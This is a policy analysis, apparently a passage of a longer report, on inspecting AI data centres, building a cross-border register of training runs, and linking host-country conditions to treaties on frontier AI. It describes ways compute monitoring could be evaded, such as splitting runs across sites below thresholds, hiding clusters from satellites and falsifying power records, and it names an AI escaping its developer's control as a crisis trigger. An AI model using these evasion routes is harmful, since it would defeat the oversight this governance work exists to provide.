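Accreditation should cover both people and organisations. The medical device regulators' forum behind the single audit has separate requirements for auditing firms and for their staff's competence (IMDRF, 2021). The panel could test data-centre inspectors by giving them a chip inventory with a few false serial numbers and seeing whether they notice. If members use private firms, the host authority should choose the firm and collect the fee from the operator, so that the firm does not depend on pleasing the company it inspects.

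On pilot visits, each team should write its report before seeing the other's. The number of large sites limits what the pilots can prove. If 12 visits produced no serious disagreement, the true rate of serious disagreement could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 12 visits (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Members should therefore compare reports item by item and continue occasional joint visits after the pilot.

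Auditing the national bodies would probably take longest. The FDA assessed 28 inspectorates in about five years, and at that rate a coalition of eight could finish in under a year and a half. Two to three years seems more likely, including the checklist and pilots, because the FDA could build on existing standards and EU audits that data-centre inspectors do not have. Until then, members could inspect their own sites and exchange reports without promising to rely on them.

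Recognition could last four years, as it does for medical device auditors. Members should publish how many inspection visits it has replaced, because an agreement can appear successful even if nobody uses it.

Suspending an inspection body requires a faster decision. Members could suspend a body for 30 days if it concealed a theft or gave away confidential information, then vote on a longer suspension without the member concerned. Sites it had approved should keep operating while inspectors from other members check the riskiest ones. If those sites had to close, companies would suffer for a regulator's failure, and governments would hesitate to suspend any inspection body.

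### Checking a site without seeing the model

Most of the specimen conditions concern chips, power and security, so an inspector can check them without opening a file of model weights. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site has about 45,000 chips, but the inspector does not have to count them all. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, the random sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap is

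*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

The inspector would need to look for 59 chips from the declared list if 5% were missing, or 299 if 1% were missing. The inspector must choose them on the day, since an operator who knew the selection in advance could move chips around. Sampling the list would not reveal chips the operator had left off it, so the inspector would also pick racks at random, compare their contents with the list and check the power meters.

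The operator could test the cap on outgoing data by trying to send a dummy file as large as the model's weights, while the inspector timed how long staff took to notice. A developer could also give the host a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code calculated from the weights file. If an investigator later needed the file, they could use the code to check whether anyone had changed it, but not to learn what the model could do.

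Training is harder to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which protects the customer's secrets but does not distinguish training from answering users' queries. An inspector could use the result to justify a request for records, but it would not prove a breach.

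Records are easy to send abroad, but video is a poor substitute for a visit. GAO found that FDA staff who toured drug factories by video could see only what the company showed them, and that thick walls and machinery sometimes disrupted the connection. Data centres also have thick walls and a lot of machinery, so video inspections there could have the same problem.

### Company secrets, classified work and spies

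A full inspection report would contain a site's customer names, network design and security weaknesses. The FDA can share trade secrets from drug inspections with a foreign government only after certifying that the government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them and getting its written promise to do so. A coalition should require the same of every member. It could also circulate a short report with the grades and the chip total, and leave the details with the host. Officials from other members who needed the details could read them there without taking a copy. South Korea might accept this arrangement with Japan more readily than a standing exchange of full reports.

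Classified customers need different treatment because the specimen exempts their work but not the rest of the site. An inspector with the host's security clearance could measure the power going into the closed area and certify only that figure to the other members. A 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 35 megawatts for 100 days on H100-equivalents, so an area drawing less than 9.6 megawatts could not complete one within a year. Members could accept such an area fairly easily. If the area drew more, no certificate could tell them whether such a run had taken place there. More efficient chips would lower the safe limit.

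Foreign intelligence services would want the inspection reports, and might try to recruit an inspector or place an officer on a team. A host's own service might try to use inspections to reach customers' data. News reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq for spying did lasting harm to trust in those inspections. A similar discovery at Narvik or Loughton could end the coalition's scheme.

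The services can't stay out entirely, because companies may need their help to defend a site against another state, as Belfield points out. But they could advise the operator separately, without joining inspections or receiving the reports automatically. Countries can already object to individual IAEA inspectors, and hosts should have the same right. If a host rejected every inspector from one member, the others should treat that as a refusal to be inspected and stop relying on its reports.

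## Turning host reports into a register of training runs

Inspectors can check the chips and meters at one data centre, but a developer can train a single model in several countries at once. To find out how large such a run is, the host countries would have to combine their reports in a training-run register, a record of each large run's size, location and developer. They have no such register yet, although several laws already require some of this information to be reported.

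### What the companies at a site know

The companies at a site can tell the host the site's power use, chips, operator and main customers, as well as which chips each customer used and for how long. Usually only the developer knows whether it was training a model or answering queries, which model it was using the chips for, and how much computation that model received in total, including at other sites.

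Even the facts about the site may be hard to collect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out the EU's energy reporting for data centres, distinguishes sites where customers install their own servers from sites where the operator supplies them. Where customers install their own, the operator may have to ask them about their equipment, and the regulation lets it collect their answers anonymously. Anonymous answers are enough for an energy total, but a register of training runs would need to link the chips to a company.

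### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, *u* is the share of that speed the run actually uses and *t* is its length in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% use perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

This is about three times the EU's threshold and a little under a third of South Korea's. Companies at the site can give the host every number except the 40%.

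The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models and accepts estimates that they believe are accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold. For many large language models, the guidelines also let developers estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Once a developer publishes those two numbers, officials can use this method to check its earlier declaration.

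The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit ones. The Commission counts operations the same way at every precision. A host that assumes 16-bit training could therefore underestimate the largest possible run by a factor of two.

Developers must also decide which work counts as training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, training includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. The hosts should copy these definitions so that developers don't have to calculate two totals. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding,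 so a court could interpret the law differently.

### Reporting laws in force or recently tried

| Duty | Who reports | Threshold | Missing from the reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Data-centre operators | 500 kilowatts | AI chips, customers | In force |
| EU model notice | Developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | Where the training took place | In force |
| Norwegian registration | Data-centre operators | 500 kilowatts | AI chips, training runs | In force |
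| British security bill | Data-centre operators | 1 megawatt, or 10 for a company's own use | AI chips, power use, customers | Before Parliament |
| US order of 2023 | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²⁰ operations per second | Smaller runs and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | Where the training took place | In force |

**EU energy reports** are too slow and too general to reveal a training run. Operators file them by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so the report covering a run in January 2026 would be due in May 2027 and would include the run only in the site's annual electricity total. The reports cover network traffic, storage and the performance of ordinary servers, but have no field for AI chips.

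The EU is adding to these rules. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed energy labels for individual data centres in September and expects the first labels in 2027. An earlier draft by the European Commission (2026) included each site's operator and location on the label. Labels with those details would give other hosts a useful list of sites but no information about training.

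A separate law on minimum performance standards may be a better opportunity. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says the Commission plans to propose the law in the second quarter of 2027, and that a public consultation is open until 14 December 2026. Hosts could ask the Commission to add chip counts to the energy database, though it might decide that AI oversight does not belong in an energy law.

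**The EU's model notice** comes from the developer, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they can expect a model to cross the threshold before training starts. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notice must give the estimated compute and how it was calculated. But the Commission cannot use the energy reports to match a notice to a data centre, because those reports do not name customers.

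Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. The authority asks who runs each site and what services the site provides, which gives a coalition a list of companies to contact.

In Britain, the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the security bill on 24 November, Business Quarter reported. The data-centre duties will begin only when ministers make further regulations. The UK government says Ofcom will be able to demand information, interview staff and enter premises, but these powers are for checking compliance with the bill. Ofcom probably could not use them to ask about training runs unless ministers added a duty to report such runs.

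**The US order of October 2023** came closest to a training-run register, because it covered both models and the places where companies could train them. Developers had to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that capacity needs 100,000 chips if each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it draws about 120 megawatts. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

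Some American states have since passed their own laws. California's applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and requires them to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has a similar threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to tell a host country whether they are using chips on its territory.

California's law and the EU's also have a gap in incident reporting that a training-run register would need to avoid. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others, who found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents when each is too small to report. A training run divided between countries raises the same problem, because each country's part could be too small to report.

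### One run in two countries

Suppose a developer trains a model at two sites, one in Norway and one in Canada, and uses 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. If both governments want to know about runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, each sees only a run that is 40% below that threshold. They need a joint record to see that the two are parts of one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For this to work, sites have to report amounts of compute well below the size of the runs the hosts want to find. If Norway and Canada asked only for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, neither site would report anything, and the governments would have nothing to add up.

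The specimen conditions require notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a reasonable reporting limit for each site would be a tenth of that. The cloud provider doesn't know how efficiently a customer uses its chips, so it would have to assume full use. The limit is then

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

per quarter, or about 1,300 H100-equivalents running continuously. Even with perfect efficiency, a developer that stayed below this limit at every site would need more than ten sites to finish a 10²⁶ run in one quarter, or three sites to finish it in a year.

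### What the register would contain

The specimen conditions already require most of the information in this table. The main additions are the provider's quarterly record of large customers' chip-hours and the codes that link one company's report to another's.

| Information | Who submits it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Site number, location and monthly energy use | Building owner | Host authority |
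| Number and model of chips | Chip owner | Host authority |
| Customer code, chip-hours and dates | Cloud provider | Host authority and register staff |
| Run number, total FLOP and share at each site | Developer | Authorities of the hosts involved and register staff |
| Model, purpose and any parent model | Developer | Authorities of the hosts involved |
| Yearly totals for the coalition | Register staff | Everyone |

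**Company codes** should identify the ultimate parent as well as the customer. Otherwise a developer could rent Norwegian chips through one subsidiary and Canadian chips through another, and the two entries would appear unrelated. Banks already identify companies by a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, and its public record usually names the parent. A host could require each large customer to provide one.

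**Run numbers** would link reports of the same training run from different sites. The first host notified of a run would put a number on its receipt, and the developer would have to give that number to every other provider it used. Register staff could then add up each site's share of the computation without counting any of it twice. If the Norwegian and Canadian providers reported large jobs for the same parent company without a run number, staff would ask the company whether the jobs were connected.

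The provider would submit its records every quarter. The developer would give notice before training, with an estimated total, and correct that total afterwards. The register should keep both the estimate and the corrected total, because developers often extend or abandon runs. A large gap between the two could mean that the developer changed its plans or that its forecasts are unreliable.

### Checking the entries

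Officials can start by calculating what share of its chips' capacity the developer claims to have used. In the 90-day example, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a declaration of 1 × 10²⁵ would imply that the developer used only 13% of their capacity. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Broken equipment or a false declaration might explain a figure as low as 13%.

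Electricity use is another way to check a host's report. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 10,000 chips running for 90 days use about 26 gigawatt-hours. If the site's meters recorded only 10, most of the declared chips were idle or not at the site. But electricity use is poor evidence of what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell from power use alone what kind of work chips are doing if a government were trying to hide it.

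Satellite images can reveal undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, but a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 40% use, 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 29 days but would need 289 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellites are therefore a much better check on South Korea's 10²⁶ threshold than on the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

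Register staff could also use ownership data to find missing entries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Staff could compare those holdings with what the companies declared, although most of the chips would be outside the coalition.

The most thorough check is to account for every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a record of its chips' work, prove that enough of the record is true, and show that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a 10²⁵ run at 40% use needs 6.9 million. If the operator could prove what the chips did for 15 million of those hours, the remaining 6.6 million would be too few for that run.

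This argument fails if each host makes it separately. Two sites with 4 million unexplained hours each could together complete the run, so the hosts would have to add up the unexplained hours as well as the declared ones. It is also hard to prove that the record is accurate. One method is to repeat samples of the declared work in a data centre that everyone trusts, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

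### Inference and training spread over many sites

A provider should report large inference jobs in chip-hours too, so that its records add up to the site's total capacity. Under the Commission's definition, the developer would count these hours towards a training run only if the model's answers became private training data. If a customer used the same chips for queries by day and training by night, the provider would need a separate entry for each use.

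The provider would still depend on the customer to say which was which. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical limit that could help, in which groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry text answers but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. A host could allow shorter reports for any hall with this arrangement. The limit would be less reliable if developers learned to train with less communication, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

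Better methods of distributed training would also let many small data centres train a model together. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips as well as buildings, and think monitors may need to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. The coalition's threshold of about 30 megawatts covers sites with roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents or more, so a company could spread a run over many smaller sites and report none of them. Lowering the threshold to 6 megawatts would cover the 5,000-chip sites but require many more companies to report. The coalition could first ask operators of smaller sites only for their chip counts, to find out how much capacity it was missing.

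When part of a training run takes place outside the coalition, the register should keep two totals: the computation that members' own providers confirmed, and the developer's figure for the whole run. Officials could use the developer's figure to decide what to ask the developer, but should not treat it as verified.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A register that still covered only runs above 10²⁶ would miss that later run.

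There is also no agreement on where to set the initial limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. They warn that the limit would have to fall over time, while smaller sites are harder to find.

The hosts could partly deal with this by recording each run's chip models, chip-hours and dates, not only whether it passed the threshold. If members later lowered the threshold, staff could search the old entries again. They could not find jobs that had been too small to report, which is another reason to set the reporting limit well below the threshold.

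The register should also name any parent model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a more capable parent, and the Commission does not count the computation that went into the parent. The new model could therefore be far more capable than officials would expect from its own FLOP total. A link to the parent's run number would alert them to this.

### Leaks of company secrets

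A rival would learn a lot from the dates and size of an unannounced training run. EU energy reporting is much less sensitive, yet DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* names confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable problems with that reporting. The EU therefore lets only the Commission and the country concerned see a site's figures. It publishes national totals, and publishes averages for a type or size of data centre only if the group has at least three sites.

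National totals would be riskier in a training-run register. If Portugal had only one large AI site, the national total would reveal that site's activity. The coalition should publish only combined figures for all members, after a delay of at least a year, and only when they cover three or more developers.

The central staff also need less information than the host authorities. They could work with coded company names and ask the hosts to identify a company only when its entries added up to a large run. The codes would need a secret key. Without one, if staff ran each public company identifier through a standard scrambling formula, a thief could do the same for the twenty or so likely developers and match the results to the stolen codes.

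Another obstacle is that Britain's planned limits on information sharing would not allow sharing with Japan and South Korea. Until those limits changed, the coalition might need to hide British entries from Japanese and Korean staff. Those two countries would then be unable to check for runs they shared with Britain.

### Runs in the United States and China

The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and the coalition probably holds less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. At first, most entries would probably concern inference, medium-sized runs by companies such as Mistral, and parts of larger runs. Even if the register were empty, someone could still be training a frontier model.

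The register's value would depend heavily on the rule that developers declare a run's total computation across all locations. Suppose an American company does 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a run in Texas and another 6 × 10²⁵ in Norway. Under that rule, it must tell Norway about a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If American pressure made the hosts count only computation on their own territory, the Norwegian share would fall below the notice threshold. The provider would still report the chip-hours, but Norway would not learn that they were part of one of the largest runs the conditions were meant to cover.

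## Connecting host conditions to proposed international regimes

The register would miss most frontier training, which takes place in the United States and China. Only a regime that included both countries could cover it, and no such regime exists. The US government sees no need for global controls on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), although China does not oppose oversight within the United Nations.

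The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. Their presidents' September summit in Washington produced no formal AI agreement, but US officials had already announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of mid-November, the talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

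Researchers have designed much more ambitious regimes. A host coalition could contribute to one only if its conditions produced something the regime needed.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge countries instead of companies. Its rules would set minimum standards for how each member state oversees civilian AI. Its models include the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that these bodies monitor whether countries adopt good regulations and sometimes check that countries enforce them.

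Members would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and ban exports of specialised chips to that country. Members might have to apply both bans to keep their own certificates, which would discourage them from trading quietly with uncertified countries.

The import ban would be hard to apply. AI now helps people write software, design parts and answer customers, so customs officers would struggle to decide which goods to stop. Chips are much easier to identify and count.

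Certification is the closest of the main designs to what a host coalition would already be doing. Under the coalition's proposed inspection procedure, auditors from two members would check each national inspectorate's legal powers, staff and reports. A certification body would check many of the same things.

### An AI agency and an allied chip agreement

Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would monitor companies and data centres directly. It would also promote AI research and share the benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Governments would build it in five phases:

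1. National AI institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through the International Network.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency monitors whether companies and states keep to the safeguards, partly by remote checks on chips.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The International Network has made progress on the early phases, but it was not set up to make rules. A host coalition would start at a later phase, with inspections of data centres.

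Belfield expects the members to be the United States and its allies. China would probably be absent because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and allied fears of espionage.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce compliance. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Only a few countries would have to take part, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would begin with a chip registry, which could initially use reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of the six is headquartered in a likely member of the host coalition.

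Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could encourage smuggling, create a divide between countries that causes resentment, and antagonise China. On China, he replies that current export controls already deny it advanced chips, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. But most allied hosts import their AI chips too. If Norway fell short of the agency's standards, it could lose its supply of chips, and the US government would have a large say in that decision.

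### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, believe such AI could cause human extinction.

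The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council governing the proposed treaty. The council could later add other states with significant power or influence over AI development, and the treaty would aim for worldwide membership. By one estimate, a US pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 such chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴.

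To verify compliance, governments would track new chips and use intelligence, sales records and power data to find existing ones. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Officials would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and members could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

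The thresholds in the specimen host conditions are too high for this treaty. The conditions require notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the size the treaty would ban. They also apply to sites of about 30 megawatts, whereas a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 H100-equivalents running for 100 days and drawing 0.35 megawatts. The hosts' inspection methods might still carry over to the treaty.

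Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A host coalition's work would be most relevant at that stage.

### What any regime would need

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and checking that chips at known sites are used within the rules. Scher and Thiergart cover similar ground. Both papers cover only detection, and a regime would also need a response to breaches.

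Governments could track chip production fairly easily because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the regime began.

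That search is the weakest part of any regime. Satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might still escape notice, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 such chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days. As training requires less computation over time, a regime that started late would have to find much smaller sites.

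At first, inspectors could provide evidence of what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors could visit known sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, all without new technology. Less intrusive checks would take longer to develop. One option is a tamper-proof processor, added to existing chips, that compares a chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, as a last resort, inspectors could have a site's power cut off.

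The table compares these needs with what a host coalition could supply. The entries are judgements, made on the assumption that the coalition includes the EU and South Korea.

| Need | What the hosts could supply | What they could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chip production | Records of Korean memory and Dutch machines | Control of chip making |
| A list of sites | Owners, chips and power use at large sites on their territory | Lists of US and Chinese sites, or of hidden ones elsewhere |
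| Evidence of what runs there | Trained inspectors, providers' records and tested procedures | Access to US and Chinese sites, or proof of what every chip did |
| A response to breaches | Fines and refusal of further power or permits | Penalties strong enough to deter a superpower |
| Agreement on methods | Common forms, units and definitions | US or Chinese consent to use them |

South Korea and the Netherlands could each restrict exports that chip makers need, as well as supply records. But restricting exports would hurt their own companies and probably cause a dispute with Washington, so the coalition should not rely on it.

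Trained inspectors would be valuable because a treaty would need many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Keeping one inspector on duty at a site around the clock takes about five people, so watching every site would take roughly 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors. The treaty would probably need fewer, because many of these data centres hold few AI chips and the draft treaty would move chips into fewer sites. If eight hosts trained ten inspectors each, those 80 people could watch only 16 sites continuously, so they would be more useful training other inspectors.

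The hosts could also offer a trusted data centre for rerunning samples of declared work. China might distrust a site in Norway or Japan because both are US allies, so Switzerland or Singapore might be better. The hosts could still contribute the security standards and some of the staff.

### Could host conditions become a building block?

Supporters of a host coalition can point out that nuclear inspection also started small. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model inspection agreement came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded. The agency now includes 178 of the 193 UN members. Arms control also developed in stages. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other surveillance that needed no cooperation.

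However, the IAEA started with a narrow scope and a broad membership. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged from the beginning, whereas a host coalition would start without either of the main AI powers. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer precedent in that respect, because it began without the United States, Russia and China. None of them has joined since.

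A better argument is that working rules shorten later talks. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full draft of the amendment, which limits certain refrigerant gases, existed years before governments were ready to agree, and this helped them act relatively quickly in 2016. If negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the hosts' checklist and training, they might save much of the two to three years a coalition would need to develop them.

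Early records would be even harder to replace. A government that starts listing the chips on its territory in 2030, rather than now, will have to trace several years' worth of chips to establish a baseline for any later regime. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could share the locations of their major AI data centres as groundwork for verification. Host countries could publish the locations of their own data centres first. Satellites can already see most large sites, so the locations alone would reveal little, and hosts could keep the security details confidential.

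The pilot would cover some of the largest developers, because Microsoft and other American companies run many of the sites the hosts would inspect. It would miss these companies' largest training runs, and probably Chinese developers altogether, so critics would be partly right to say that little would be learned from it.

The hosts would also be solving an easier problem than a treaty's verification body would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a national regulator and a treaty's verification body need substantially different things from hardware checks. A company that lies to Norway about its chips cannot easily change the grid operator's meter readings, but a government that wanted to hide a training run could order its grid operator to falsify them.

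Military work is another gap. Schwab and colleagues found that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments frequently don't publish their rules for those areas. The specimen conditions also exempt classified work, the work that rivals would most want to check.

To make their pilot more realistic, the hosts could have one member's intelligence service try to hide a training run at a government-owned site while inspectors from another member looked for it. If the inspectors failed to find it, the hosts would learn that their procedures were not ready for a treaty between rivals.

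A coalition of US allies might also deepen the division between the US and Chinese blocs. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests this division is already growing. The risk seems greater with Belfield's chip agreement, which would deny some countries chips they want, than with siting conditions, which apply only to companies that choose to build in a member state and could treat Chinese and American operators alike. Beijing could still object that a group without China had written the rules.

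The conditions could also move training to places the hosts cannot monitor. On the middle estimate, 9% of the compute planned for training-only sites would go elsewhere. A move to Texas would do little lasting damage to a later treaty, because any treaty that covered frontier training would have to cover Texas. It would be worse if the compute moved to countries outside both the coalition and the treaty, or to sites below 10 megawatts, which satellites can miss.

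There is therefore a fairly strong case that common host conditions could supply methods and records for an international regime, but only a weak case that they would help bring about political agreement. A common form used in Norway and Japan gives neither the United States nor China a new reason to accept limits.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on effective global rules without a crisis. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology.

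A crisis could change these calculations for a short time. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to harm that major countries shared, regulators with the authority to act, and broad agreement about what had gone wrong. But Covid-19 left few lasting arrangements for cooperation. Governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

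A few case studies cannot show how often a crisis leads to good rules, and waiting for a crisis could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. *The Closing Window* lists the development of such models as one of the changes that could make a regime infeasible. The event that persuaded governments to cooperate could therefore make cooperation much less effective. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe preparing for a crisis as second best.

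Preparation would be useful whether or not a crisis came. They recommend draft agreements with a fixed core and interchangeable parts, so that governments can choose what suits the emergency. A host coalition could prepare an emergency annex to its conditions with the following parts:

- **Triggers.** Examples might be the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and is operating in several countries.
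- **Wider reporting.** Providers would have 72 hours to report all jobs above a much lower limit, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller sites would have to declare their chips.
- **A pause on training.** Hosts could stop large training runs for 14 days while existing services kept operating. A longer pause would need approval from a court or parliament.
- **Evidence.** Companies would preserve access logs and records of chip use, so that investigators could trace where a model had run.

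The pause would be the hardest part to agree on, because most hosts would probably resist any power to suspend a site. Limiting the pause to training, and to two weeks, might make it acceptable. Each government would still need to pass a law in advance, since an annex cannot give a national regulator new powers. Preserving evidence is much less controversial and could prevent some of the kind of arguments over blame that weakened the response to Covid-19.

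Host countries need to prepare people for a crisis, as well as texts. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the AI institutes of allied countries form rapid-response teams, possibly within the International Network. Each host could name an official who is always on call, and the group could rehearse a crisis once a year. It could also ask the US and Chinese governments for a contact on their planned incident line, because an incident that began in either country could quickly reach data centres in hosts such as Japan and the UK.

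### Leaving room for other states

Other states will find it easier to join later if the founders write the terms of entry at the start. Any country should be able to join if it applies the conditions and passes the same audit as existing members, whatever its alliances. Open membership would also help the hosts defend shared approvals under trade law.

New members could join in steps. India, for example, might share a list of its large sites in the first year, add chip declarations in the second and accept foreign inspectors only after that. Each step would bring its own benefits. Once India shared its list, for instance, it could see other members' lists. A country could send inspectors abroad only if it also accepted foreign inspectors.

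Keeping inspectors away from model weights would make it easier for China to take part. The hosts' basic checks cover chips, power and physical security, so they avoid some of what China finds unacceptable. China would still have concerns about espionage, as might an American company with a site in China.

The register's detailed entries would also be useful under a treaty whose rules the founders did not choose, because treaty officials could search them using a different threshold. But if that threshold were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the hosts would need to lower their own reporting threshold before the treaty took effect.

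Finally, the founding text should let members transfer work to a wider body without dissolving the coalition. Euratom kept its own inspectors after the IAEA began to use their findings. A future AI agency could likewise rely on host inspectors for routine visits, provided it could repeat any visit itself. Members could keep stricter conditions than those of the wider regime.
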